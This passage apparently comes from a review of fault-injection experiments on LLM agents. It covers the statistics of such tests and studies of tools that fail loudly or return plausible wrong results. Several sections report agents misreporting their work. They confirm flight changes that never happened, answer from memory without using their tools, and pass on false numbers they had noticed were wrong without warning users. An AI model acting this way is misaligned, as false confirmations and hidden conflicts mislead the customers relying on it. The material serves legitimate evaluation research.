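Reducing the percentage also does not reduce the total number of people exposed to the fault if the engineers want the same certainty, because about 790 conversations still have to go through it. A smaller group spreads those conversations over more days, which gives the engineers time to notice harm and stop. If the true drop is 20 points, the full experiment would cause about 158 extra failures, but a drop that large should become visible long before the end.

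If the engineers repeat an ordinary statistical test every day and stop at the first significant result, they will have many false alarms. To stop early, they need a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. Bhardwaj reports that one such method, the sequential probability ratio test, needed 78% fewer runs than a test with a fixed sample size. The reduction depends on how clear the result is, so an agent close to the margin will still need many runs.

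Engineers can avoid the risk to real customers by testing offline with simulated customers, but repeated runs are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so a test suite with 50 scenarios and 100 runs of each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time engineers run it.

### Faults that reach only some runs

The numbers above hold only if every run in the experimental group encounters the fault. Often only a fraction *d* of them do, because the others never call the faulty tool. If the fault lowers the success rate of the affected runs by *D*, the whole group's rate falls by only *d* × *D*. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it grows by a factor of 1/*d*².

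Suppose the airline breaks its refund tool, which one conversation in ten uses. A 20-point drop in those conversations is a two-point drop overall. Ruling out a two-point drop takes about 5,000 runs per group, or 495 days, compared with 50 runs per group, or five days, for a 20-point drop.

The airline can save much of this time by comparing only the conversations that reach the refund tool, which reduces the penalty from 1/*d*² to 1/*d*. It needs 50 of these conversations per group, so it must assign about 500 conversations to each group, which takes 50 days. Companies that test new features on websites call this triggered analysis. In *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation*, Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues (2022) give the example of a shop that adds a video to one product's page. Customers who never open the page cannot respond to the video, so including them only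 makes its effect harder to detect.

The conclusion then applies only to the triggered conversations. To estimate the effect on all customers, the engineers can multiply the result by the share of conversations that are triggered, as *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes. They also need to know which control conversations reached the tool, so the injector has to record the calls where it would have injected a fault.

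Triggered analysis works because the two groups are treated the same up to the first eligible call. The fault cannot have influenced the agent's decision to call the refund tool, so the conversations that reach this point are comparable. They are no longer comparable after the first fault, because an error may cause the agent to retry, give up or try another tool, which affects the number of later calls.

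Selecting conversations by whether they make a later call can mislead. In a hypothetical test, 100 conversations in each group reach their first flight search. Sixty are easy and succeed 90% of the time, and 40 are hard and succeed 65% of the time, so 80% succeed overall. In the control group, only the hard conversations need a second search. In the experimental group, the first search always returns an error, so the agent searches again in all 100 conversations, and the second search works. Both groups still have an 80% success rate, so the fault has done no harm. But if the engineers compare only the conversations with a second search, they find 80% success with the fault and 65% without it, so the fault appears to help.

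A similar mistake is to remove runs in which the injector should have acted but didn't. In the shop described by Wong and colleagues, some customers' phones fail to download the settings for the video, perhaps because of a weak connection, which may also make those customers less likely to buy anything. The control group needs no download, so removing the failures would leave the video group with better-connected customers than the other group. The shop should therefore keep everyone who was due to see the video. Experiments on agents should likewise keep every run assigned a fault, even if none occurs, as happened in 55 of the 450 runs by Iannillo and colleagues.

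*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) requires, for triggered analysis, that neither a unit's own assignment nor any other unit's affects whether it triggers. Engineers can check this by comparing the share of each group that reaches the first eligible call, which should be about the same. A clear imbalance would suggest that the experiment affected the conversations earlier than planned. For example, a customer might meet the fault on Monday and give up on the agent, or the agent's memory store might record the failure and lead the agent to avoid the tool on Tuesday. The safest comparison therefore starts at each customer's first eligible call in the whole experiment and counts everything after it.

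### Running the same tasks with and without the fault

Offline, engineers can run every task twice, once with the fault and once without it. This paired design removes differences in task difficulty between the two groups of runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this threshold to about eight points, and also averaging over many runs of each question reduces it to between two and four.

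Pairing helps less if the model is very random. Suppose that 60% of the airline's tasks always succeed without a fault and the other 40% succeed half the time, which again makes 80% overall. With a five-point margin and a harmless fault, a paired test needs about 495 pairs, compared with 790 runs per group without pairing. Pairing would save nothing if every task had the same 80% chance of success. If the agent always gave the same result on the same task, any difference within a pair would be due to the fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) comes close to this by using software that makes the model produce the same tokens on every rerun.

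With an ordinary model, a single pair of runs is weak evidence about any one task. In the example above, two runs without any fault would have different outcomes on about 20 tasks in 100. Chance alone would produce about ten tasks that succeed only without the fault, so an engineer who finds ten cannot conclude that the fault broke them. McNemar's test, a common test for paired results, compares the number of tasks that changed in each direction. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) cautions that the test treats each outcome as fixed and does not measure how much a repeated run would differ. Its researchers therefore repeated many of their runs.

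Control-against-control runs measure this variation directly. The engineers compare two groups that both work normally, using the same measurements and stopping rules as the real experiment. With a 5% significance test, about one comparison in 20 should show a difference by chance. If many more do, the assignment may be uneven or the test may underestimate the noise. The airline can do much of this without new runs by repeatedly splitting its records of past conversations into two random groups. The engineers can also add a null injection as a third group if they set a margin for that comparison too.

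One reason a test underestimates the noise is that its runs are clustered by task. Forty runs of one task are less informative than single runs of 40 different tasks, because the repeated runs share the same difficulty. The intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting for agents, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If this correlation is *ρ* and each task is run *k* times, the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

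In the airline example, *ρ* is 0.375. Suppose each group gets 20 different tasks and runs each one 40 times, for 800 runs per group. The divisor is about 15.6, so those runs give only as much information as about 51 independent runs. That is enough for a margin of 20 points, whereas 800 independent runs would allow a five-point margin.

Using the same 20 tasks in both groups removes most of this problem if the fault affects all of them alike. But a broken refund tool, for example, could completely ruin two tasks and leave the other 18 untouched. The engineers would need more tasks, not more runs of the same 20, to learn how common such tasks are among real customers. In live traffic, the cluster is often the customer, who may come back several times with the same complicated booking. An experiment that assigns customers to groups should therefore also count customers, not conversations, as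 its independent units.

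## Controlled experiments with tools that report their failure

In 2026, two teams injected faults into agents' tools and got nearly opposite results. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found that most of their 15 models coped almost perfectly. Iannillo and colleagues found that their agents' average score fell by 60%. Most of the faults in both experiments were announced failures, such as error messages and timeouts. The results differ mainly because the Princeton faults were rare and brief, while most of the faults in Iannillo's experiment affected every tool until the end of the run.

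### Rare, brief faults

The Princeton team used two benchmarks, the corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 questions in GAIA. Each GAIA question has one short correct answer and requires an agent to browse the web, read files or run code.

In the runs with faults, every call had a 20% chance of triggering one. The injector then chose the type at random:

| Type of fault | Share of faults |
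|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Rate limit (too many requests) | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Malformed response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

The tools report the first four types of fault, which make up 90% of the total. With the other three, the tools return damaged data, which an agent may not notice.

The team's score for fault robustness is:

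*R* = min(*A*₁ / *A*₀, 1)

Here *A*₀ is the success rate without faults and *A*₁ is the success rate with them. If an agent does better with faults than without, the cap reduces its score to 1.

The cap lowers the average score because it removes chance gains above 1 but keeps chance losses. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with or without faults, and the team measures each rate on 130 independent runs. Chance would typically move the uncapped ratio by about 0.06 in either direction. With every ratio above 1 reduced to 1, the average score over many such experiments would be about 0.975, as if the fault did slight harm. The cap can also hide a real loss. If the faults reduced the agent's successes by 5%, it would still score exactly 1 in more than one experiment in five.

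Most models scored close to 1 on the airline tasks, and scores on GAIA were also high. The same models varied much more when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions. They found this surprising, since a server error seems a more serious problem than an unusual phrasing. They caution that the faults they injected are only a small part of what agents encounter in practice.

The way the experiment handled retries may explain much of the result. According to the paper's appendix, the agent can retry a failed call up to three times. In the pseudocode printed there, however, the injector does the retrying itself, before the agent sees any error. After triggering a fault, it makes up to three attempts to recover, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If one succeeds, the agent receives the normal result with a delay of at most 0.3 seconds. The agent sees the fault only if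 all three attempts fail, so the probability for each call is:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the real program followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls failed from the agent's point of view. The programs that ran the agents also retried temporary failures, which may have hidden some of the remaining failures.

A booking change with three tool calls would then have about a 6% chance of at least one fault, so an agent that gave up at every error would still score 0.94. On a task with ten calls, the chance of a fault would be about 19% and the same agent would score 0.81. Scores near the maximum are therefore weak evidence that the models can recover from errors, especially on short tasks.

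### A fault profile from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues based the faults they injected on problems people had reported. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers, including their bug reports and proposed code changes. After filtering, 57,240 discussion threads remained. GPT-4o classified each thread by the type of failure and how long it lasted. To check this, two senior researchers labelled 117 threads by hand, with high agreement.

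About three-quarters of the threads did not describe a failure. The fault profile is based on the 13,824 threads that did and that GPT-4o could classify fully. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the profile, silent faults 19.1%, and delayed or missing replies 9.7%. By persistence, 91.3% of the faults are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient.

Few people file a bug report about a problem that goes away by itself, so these figures probably overstate how many failures are permanent. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result a stress profile. The threads show only which kinds of failure people report most, not how often tools fail.

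The team tested gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and a planning loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench. The 25 tasks included looking up information about national parks and converting units. Each agent attempted every task three times without the injector, three times with a null injection and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers from 0 to 10.

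The null injection added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call, and no agent's average score differed by more than 0.55 points from its score without the injector. The researchers used the null runs as the control and paired each with a faulty run of the same task. With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23. The injector's own disturbance is far too small to explain this 4.85-point drop.

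The drop is less surprising given how severe the faults were. At the first tool call of a run, the injector drew one fault from the profile. If the fault was permanent, it affected every later call to every tool. In about two-thirds of the draws, this meant that all the tools returned errors until the run ended.

An agent in this position has no working tool to switch to, but many kept trying. The planning loop responded to 68% of its failed calls by calling a different tool. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. Where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, the reasoning often attributed the failure to the wording or format of the model's own request. They found no case in which the model worked out whether an error was permanent.

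### Runs without a fault

No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs assigned one. In 29 of these, the agent made no tool calls, so the injector had nothing to act on. In the other 26, the injector drew an intermittent fault that never occurred. An intermittent fault had at most a 10% chance of affecting each call, and half of the runs had two calls or fewer.

Without these 55 runs, the average score drops by 67% instead of 60%, but the remaining runs are no longer a random sample. The excluded tasks were already somewhat harder for the agents, averaging 7.61 under null injection, compared with 8.15 for the rest.

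The runs that encountered a fault scored 2.72 on average. More faults in a run did not lower the score further, probably because the first one usually marked the start of a permanent failure. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults the injector delivered were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no information about brief faults.

### Six kinds of outcome

The researchers sorted the 450 runs into six categories:

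- **Partial degradation** (56% of runs): the agent gives an answer, but a much worse one than usual.
- **Unaffected** (7% to 19%, depending on the agent): the answer is as good as usual.
- **Non-completion** (30 runs): the agent crashes or reaches a limit on time or steps.
- **Tool bypass** (27 runs): the agent gives a plausible answer without evidence from its tools.
- **Graceful degradation:** the agent admits that a tool is unavailable and offers an alternative.
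- **Catastrophic completion:** the agent finishes, but its answer contains nothing useful.

The paper's examples show how hard it is to tell graceful degradation from catastrophic completion. An agent with a broken map tool said that it could not search for nearby places and offered to try another way. The researchers called this graceful degradation, but the judge gave it zero on every measure. Another agent apologised that it could not run its fortune-telling tools. It also got zero, but the researchers called this a catastrophic completion.

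A third agent had to find upcoming AI conferences. When its tools denied it access, it answered from memory. The judge gave it 9.4 for completing the task and 9.8 for appropriate use of tools, so the run counted as unaffected. The answer may well have been good, because a model can know about major conferences from its training data, but an airline agent that listed flights from memory would be inventing them.

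Tool bypass was not mainly a response to faults. It also occurred in 21 runs with a null injection, and only the agents built with OpenAI's framework did it more often when there were faults. In one of these runs, an agent converted units itself, without ever calling the broken tool, and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

### Testing the effect of persistence

Measuring how much a fault's persistence matters requires comparing brief and permanent faults on the same tasks. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Tools Fail* with a benchmark called ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, including ones for booking flights and sending emails. They worked out every valid sequence of tool calls for each task in advance, so they knew whether an agent could get around a broken tool.

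Each task had a version without a fault, one with a transient error and one with a permanent error. A transient error affected only the first call to the chosen tool, while a permanent one affected every call to it. All nine models received the same error for the same task. Two further versions used silent faults, which were much harder to handle.

The tasks have four structures. Some have only one possible route, so the right response to a permanent error is to stop and report it. In others, the agent can replace the broken tool directly, or has to find a different sequence of several tools. The longest tasks combine several such choices. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, show how much both persistence and structure matter:

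| Structure of the task | No fault | Transient error | Permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible route | 82% | 74% | 5% |
| A direct replacement for the tool | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| A different sequence of tools | 74% | 78% | 38% |
| Several of these choices | 49% | 48% | 28% |

Each figure is the success rate on 100 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. Transient errors did hardly any harm. Permanent errors also did little harm when another tool could do the same job, but they caused most tasks to fail when none could. The experiment by Iannillo and colleagues resembles that last case, because a permanent fault left the agent with no other tool.

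Zhu and colleagues also measured recovery among the runs that reached the fault. They counted an agent as recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no other route existed. When the prompt warned about tool failures, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of transient errors but only 38% of permanent ones. These are not task success rates, because an agent can recover from the error and still fail later in the task.

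The transient and permanent errors also had different messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. A transient error might be "Service Temporarily Unavailable", while a permanent one might be "Tool Permanently Removed". Real tools may give the same message for both, so choosing the right response could be harder in practice than in ToolMaze.

Gemini 3.1 Pro connects these results with the Princeton experiment, since it was among the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. In ToolMaze, with the standard prompt, a preview version of the model succeeded on 71% of tasks without faults, 60% with transient errors and 30% with permanent errors. The Princeton formula would give it scores of 0.84 for transient errors and 0.42 for permanent ones. The two gpt-oss models, which are much smaller, kept 0.40 of their average score in the bug-report experiment. The tasks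 and scales differ, so the closeness of 0.42 and 0.40 is partly a coincidence. Still, the ToolMaze result shows that a strong model can score well below the ceiling when the fault is permanent.

The score of 0.84 also suggests that brief faults can do noticeable harm if agents encounter them often enough. ToolMaze places a fault on the agent's route in every faulty run, whereas most short runs in the Princeton experiment would have had no visible fault.

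### The reliability surface

Persistence is only one of the conditions that affect an agent's reliability. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposes measuring three others together. The result is a function called the reliability surface:

*R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*)

*R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*) is the average probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of a task. Here *ε* is how much the experimenter has reworded the instructions, and *λ* is how often tools fail. For example, *R*(2, 0.1, 0.2) is the average probability of succeeding twice in a row with light rewording and a medium level of faults.

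An agent might cope with a confusing request or a failed search alone but not with both in one conversation, so measuring these conditions together could reveal problems that separate tests miss. A chaos experiment on live traffic would include such combinations because real customers phrase their requests in many ways.

Gupta measured only a small part of the surface, using 20 tasks and two now-old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each agent ran every task twice (*k* = 2) at each of three levels of rewording, both with and without faults, which gives six points on the surface. With only one level of faults, the experiment cannot show whether reliability declines gradually or collapses beyond some threshold. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of tasks completed successfully both times fell from 96.9% under the easiest conditions to 84.0% under the hardest.

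Agents in this experiment could overcome the errors that the tools reported by retrying. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 errors, or 81%. A more complex one that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, or 67%. This difference could easily be due to chance, though Gupta concludes from it that simpler agents are more robust.

The comparison of fault types is even less certain. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with only rate limits, 79 of 80 with only timeouts and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. Gupta calls rate limits the most harmful type, but they caused only two more failures than the mixture. Ranking the types reliably would require many more runs or more harmful faults.

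### Do stronger models cope better?

The data from Iannillo and colleagues do not establish the claim in their paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". They compared the share of its normal score that each model kept when there were faults. The estimated difference between the larger and the smaller model was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could be much more robust than the other. The researchers note that they cannot exclude a modest effect in either direction.

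The two models also scored about equally well on these tasks in completed runs with a null injection (no fault), at 8.13 and 8.37, so the comparison tests the effect of size more than ability. The larger model finished fewer runs with faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%, but about half of that gap was also present without faults.

ToolMaze includes a similar pair of models. Qwen3.5-397B has more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, but both succeeded on about 42% of tasks without faults. The larger model recovered from 28% of permanent errors and the smaller one from 23%. Across six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in size adds about 18 percentage points to the success rate without faults, but only five to the recovery rate. This trend rests on only six models from several developers. The recovery rate also includes silent faults, which all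 the models handled so badly that their scores differed little, whatever their size.

Ability does help when a model can do the tool's job itself. Iannillo's earlier pilot study gave agents simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, with tools that failed for the whole run. When the tools hung, OpenAI's o3 answered correctly in 9 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for GPT-4. In every successful run, the agent never called the hanging tool. Skipping the tool would not help an agent that needs current information, even though it could look like fault tolerance. When a task required today's date and the date tool was unreachable, the older models assumed that it was 2023.

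A warning in the prompt sometimes made more difference than the choice of model. With ToolMaze's standard prompt, transient errors reduced the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 49%. When the prompt said that tools might fail and explained how to respond, the success rate with these errors was 75.5%. The warning helped less with permanent errors, raising the success rate from 27% to 39.5%. Developers can easily add such a warning, but an experiment that includes it doesn't measure how the agent behaves without one.

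The agent framework may matter too. In the bug-report experiment, agents built with LangChain lost about 0.9 fewer points than those using the planning loop. The evidence is borderline, and the planning-loop agents also made more tool calls, so they encountered more faults. Frameworks also differ in how they present an error to the model, which can affect what it does next.

### Finishing a task and admitting failure

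The same runs can look robust or fragile depending on the measure. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the agents finished 98% of runs with a null injection and 93% with faults. They therefore kept 0.95 of their normal completion rate, but only 0.40 of their normal score from the judge. An airline that monitored only completion rates would hardly notice that most of its agent's answers had become useless.

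However, scoring does not explain the high results at Princeton, because those tests required the right database state or the right answer, not just a finished task. The judge in the other experiment was not simply too harsh either, since it gave some honest agents zero but also rewarded answers from memory. When the researchers counted task fulfilment only for runs with at least some appropriate tool use, the drop caused by the faults grew from 58% to 63%.

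A more basic limitation of both kinds of score is that they don't distinguish an agent that admits a failure from one that falsely claims success. Suppose the airline's update tool is permanently broken. One agent tells every customer that it could not change the booking and offers a transfer to a human. Another tells every customer that the change is complete. Neither changes the database, so both have a success rate of zero on these requests. Only the first has degraded gracefully, because the second agent's customers could be stranded at the airport after relying on changes that were never made.

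A better test would record separately whether the agent completed the task, whether it made any harmful changes and whether its final message was true. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to look for harm such as incorrect refunds, but they report this separately from fault robustness, so their results do not show whether faults make such harm more common.

Zhu and colleagues come closer by giving agents credit for stopping when a task has become impossible. They also measure wasted effort. If a successful agent uses *c* tool calls after the fault and the minimum was *c*\*, its recovery cost is 1 − *c*\*/*c*. An agent that takes six calls where three were enough scores 0.5, and one that fails scores 1. Runs that never reach the broken tool count as zero in the average, so a weak agent that goes wrong before reaching it can appear efficient.

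The ToolMaze tasks with only one route directly test whether agents stop and report a failure. After a permanent error, an agent can succeed only by ending the task properly. With the standard prompt, the nine models did so in 1% to 9% of cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 9%.

The standard prompt may be partly responsible. It forbids agents to report a step as completed without a result from the tool, but it also requires them to complete every part of the task and gives no instructions for when they can't. The other prompt tells them to stop and explain which step failed and why. With this prompt, the success rate rose from 6% to 14% for MiniMax-M2.7, from 1% to 12% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 1% to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B.

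An agent also fails the test if it keeps retrying until it reaches the limit of 25 steps, so the remaining failures are not all lies. An airline customer would then wait a long time without an answer, which is less harmful than a false confirmation. A test of honesty would have to count the two kinds of failure separately.

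## Controlled experiments with tools that return plausible wrong results

If an airline's update tool reports success without changing the booking, the agent may confirm a flight that the customer does not have. Several teams tested agents with silent faults like this in 2026, and most counted how often the agent accepted the false result. That count is easy to misread because only some of the agents had seen evidence against the result.

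### Why retries and error handlers fail

Error handlers and retry code run when a call raises an error or exceeds its time limit, so a wrong result in the right format triggers neither.

Real services return plausible wrong results. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four versions of one query to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. A search for the seniority "vp" and the company size "51,200" (51 to 200 employees) found 28,417 people. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" gave no results, because the service does not use that term. Writing the size as "51-200" gave 160,884 results, the same number as leaving the size out, because the service ignored the size in that format. All four replies had a success status code. When twelve models used services with this problem, they detected the failure in 12% of cases, and in 41% they wrongly told the user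 that no matching records existed.

The researchers are affiliated with Monid, a company that sells access to such services, but the problem also occurs outside its catalogue. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public interfaces to research databases.

A program could send every call twice, but this helps only if the fault is brief. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, asked agents 24 questions about public data tables and corrupted the results of their calculations. The agents then restarted each question twice with correct results and twice with results that were still corrupted. All 48 attempts with correct results succeeded, and all 48 with corrupted results failed. Dip and colleagues used permanent faults in their main experiment, where 74.4% of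 answers were wrong when every call was sent twice, compared with 74.0% when calls were sent once. Repeating calls also risks making the same booking or payment twice.

When a fault is brief, agents often recover without special protection. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* replaced one important search result in each run and left later results unchanged. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, mostly without mentioning the conflict.

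If the fault lasts, the model has to notice it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared announced errors with silent faults, where the tool returns a plausible wrong value, on the same 24 tasks. The agents treated announced errors as a problem in 91.3% of runs and silent faults in 58.8%. The 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked.

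Kraishan told two of the models to check every result, but this made no measurable difference. A similar warning had helped in *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study that used a broken calculator. But in that study the models judged a single result on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to spot the error in the middle of a longer task.

### A flight change that never happened

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recorded what evidence each agent had seen by the time it used a false result. It injected four kinds of silent fault into τ-bench's simulated airline and online shop. It tested five models: DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model attempted a task with a fault only if it had already solved that task without one. Three of the models ran the tasks three times, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults.

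In the main example, a customer asks to change the flight on a reservation. The injector blocks the update but returns `status: success`. The agent can discover this by calling `get_reservation_details`, which still shows the old flight. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and reads the reservation only afterwards. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first but still tells the customer that the flight has changed.

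Both customers receive the same false confirmation, but only one agent had evidence in its context that the confirmation was false. He et al. define three terms to distinguish such runs.

An agent adopts a false result if it treats the result as true in a later message or action. Using the result only to check it does not count as adoption.

Valid counterevidence is information in the agent's context that contradicts the false result. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty reply, and the injector must not have altered it to match the fault. It must concern the right record at the right time. A copy of the reservation from before the update, for example, cannot show whether the update worked. The agent must also have enough information to see the contradiction. In the shop, a product record contradicts a wrong option on an order only once the agent can tell which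 version of the product the customer ordered.

First use is the first message or action after the fault that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong. If *e* is the step at which the counterevidence is complete and *u* is the step of first use, there are three possibilities:

- *e* < *u*: The counterevidence is early, so the agent could have avoided the error.
- *u* < *e* < ∞: The counterevidence is late, so the agent can only correct itself.
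- *e* = ∞: The counterevidence never appears in the run.

### How often the models adopted the faults

The results below cover each model's first run of each task. The adoption figures for the wrong product option leave out ten control cases.

| Fault | What contradicts it | Runs with early counterevidence | Adoption in all runs | Adoption with early counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The return date is too early | The outbound flight in the same reply | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
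| The payment type is wrong | The payment identifier in the same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item has the wrong option | The shop's product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 | 15 of 25 |
| The flight change has no effect | The reservation, read after the update | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 | 17 of 57 |

The agents adopted the false flight change in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 57 of those 101 runs, they never saw the unchanged reservation. They saw it in the other 44, but only 17 times before they first used the false change. So only those 17 runs support a claim that agents confirm changes despite contrary evidence.

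The agent adopted the fault in all 84 runs where it had not seen the unchanged reservation before replying, but in only 30% of the runs where it had. Those 84 runs therefore account for most of the 72% adoption rate.

The return-date fault is better evidence of poor judgement, because the agents had enough information to notice it. It put the return flight before the outbound one, and both dates were in the same reply. The agents still used the false date in all 149 runs.

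### How the agent's choices change the test

The flight change was a very different test for each of the five models because they differed in whether and when they saw the unchanged reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it before first use in all 29 runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. GPT-5.6 Terra also adopted the fault in all 25 runs, but in 20 of them it read the reservation after first use.

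DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both have an adoption rate of 100%, although GPT-5.6 Terra usually found the evidence in the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw an unchanged reservation in the flight-change runs, so those runs cannot show how it would respond to one. When models repeated a task, the kind of timing also changed in 11 of the 89 combinations of model and task with usable repetitions.

Small changes to an agent's instructions or tools can greatly affect how often it adopts a wrong result. He and colleagues repeated the flight-change test on four of the models with and without a cue to read the reservation again. Without the cue, the agents re-read the reservation in 18 of 115 runs instead of 61, and always too late to prevent the error. They adopted the wrong result in all 115 runs, up from 76 with the cue. An experimenter could therefore report an adoption rate of 66% or 100% for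 the same models and fault, depending on one cue.

Both figures are useful to an airline that wants to know how often a false success would reach its customers. An adoption rate measures this for a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, and the experiment also suggests an easy improvement. But the rate alone cannot show that an agent ignored evidence, and two models' rates may differ more because of how often they re-read records than because of how they weigh a contradiction.

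Dividing the runs by when the counterevidence appears does not fully solve this problem, because the agent's own actions determine which group a run falls into. The groups may therefore differ in other ways, just as conversations with a second flight search differ from those without one. He and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive, not causal. An experimenter could instead add the unchanged reservation to the context at a fixed point in randomly chosen runs. The return-date and payment faults come close to this, because the counterevidence arrives in the same reply as the fault.

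The agent may also correct itself later. In 26 of the 27 runs where it saw the reservation too late, it had stopped endorsing the false change by the end. Of the 17 agents that adopted the fault despite early counterevidence, 14 still endorsed it. A test that graded only the final message would pass most of the late corrections, even though the customer had already received a false confirmation. He and colleagues recommend measuring prevention, later correction and repair separately, because apologizing to a customer does not restore their lost seat.

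### Finding the first error automatically

He and colleagues had three people read 120 runs with faults to identify when each agent first relied on the false result. A fourth person settled disagreements. The researchers then tested how well automatic methods could reproduce these judgements.

A program that checks only the format of tool replies detected none of the adoptions, as expected with silent faults. A language model that read the transcript, the tool descriptions and the airline's or shop's policy detected 56% of adoptions and found the exact step of the first error in 34% of the runs where the reviewers could locate it. When the researchers also told the model what the fault was and what would contradict it, it detected 83% and found the exact step in 49%. With similar information, AgentRx, a system for diagnosing failed agent runs, detected 82% and found the exact step in 51%.

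These judges often reported that an agent had adopted a fault when it had only encountered one. The better-informed language model gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent encountered a fault without adopting it, and wrongly reported adoption in 16 of them. It made the same mistake in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault. An experimenter who relied on this judge would usually miss cases where an agent resisted a false result.

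AgentRx made a different error with agents that never checked, missing most of their adoptions. It detected 93% of adoptions when the counterevidence came early and 90% when it came late, but only 9% when it never appeared. If nothing in the transcript contradicts the tool, a judge that reads only the transcript has much the same difficulty as the agent. When comparing two agents, such a judge could favour the one that checks less.

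The injector's log and the database show what really happened, so an experimenter can check the agent's statements against them. This is more dependable than asking a model to classify the agent's behaviour from a transcript. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language-model judges agreed only moderately about types of behaviour, with a kappa of 0.58 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their kappa rose to 0.91 when they compared answers from the same runs with the truth.

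### Adoption by type of tool

In *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of tool across 14 models. For web search, they asked factual questions and replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible alternative, such as Olaf Scholz instead of Friedrich Merz in a question about the German chancellor. For delegation to another agent, they put a false claim into a summary of a document. For code execution, they changed the numbers a program printed.

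Yang and colleagues count adoption only in the final answer, so an agent that corrects itself in time does not count. They also measure an override rate, which is the adoption rate on the items that the model gets right without the tool:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another agent | 28.7% | 40.5% | 27.2% |
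| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.4% | 33.4% |

The 68.0% for web search does not by itself mean that the models were careless. People give agents a search tool because the model's own knowledge may be out of date, and an agent that rejected every surprising result would gain little from searching. The researchers also altered the correct answer wherever it appeared in the results, so another search could not easily expose the error. Often the only evidence against the false answer was the model's memory, which would not count as counterevidence under He and colleagues' definition.

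The override rate is more informative because it excludes questions that the model could not answer. But a model that correctly remembers last year's chancellor may still be right to defer to a newer source. Deferring is harder to justify for facts that never change, yet the models adopted 59.7% of the false answers to those questions.

It is harder to defend the models for adopting wrong code results, because they could do most of the arithmetic themselves. They did use some judgement about plausibility, adopting 56.4% of the altered numbers that kept the right sign but only 14.3% of those with the sign reversed.

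In many runs, the model noticed the conflict and did not tell the user. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, which mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs where they adopted the false number. In most of those runs, they had also worked out the correct value. Across all 14 models, only 1.8% of the final answers that used a false number from the code tool included a warning to the user, compared with 5.3% for web search. By the standard of graceful degradation, an unreported conflict is itself a failure, because the user has no reason to check the answer.

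Six models adopted 40.2% of the false values returned by the code tool but only 1.8% of those supplied by the user. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to the tool, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trust. The gap still means that a test with false statements in the prompt is a poor substitute for injecting a fault into the tool.

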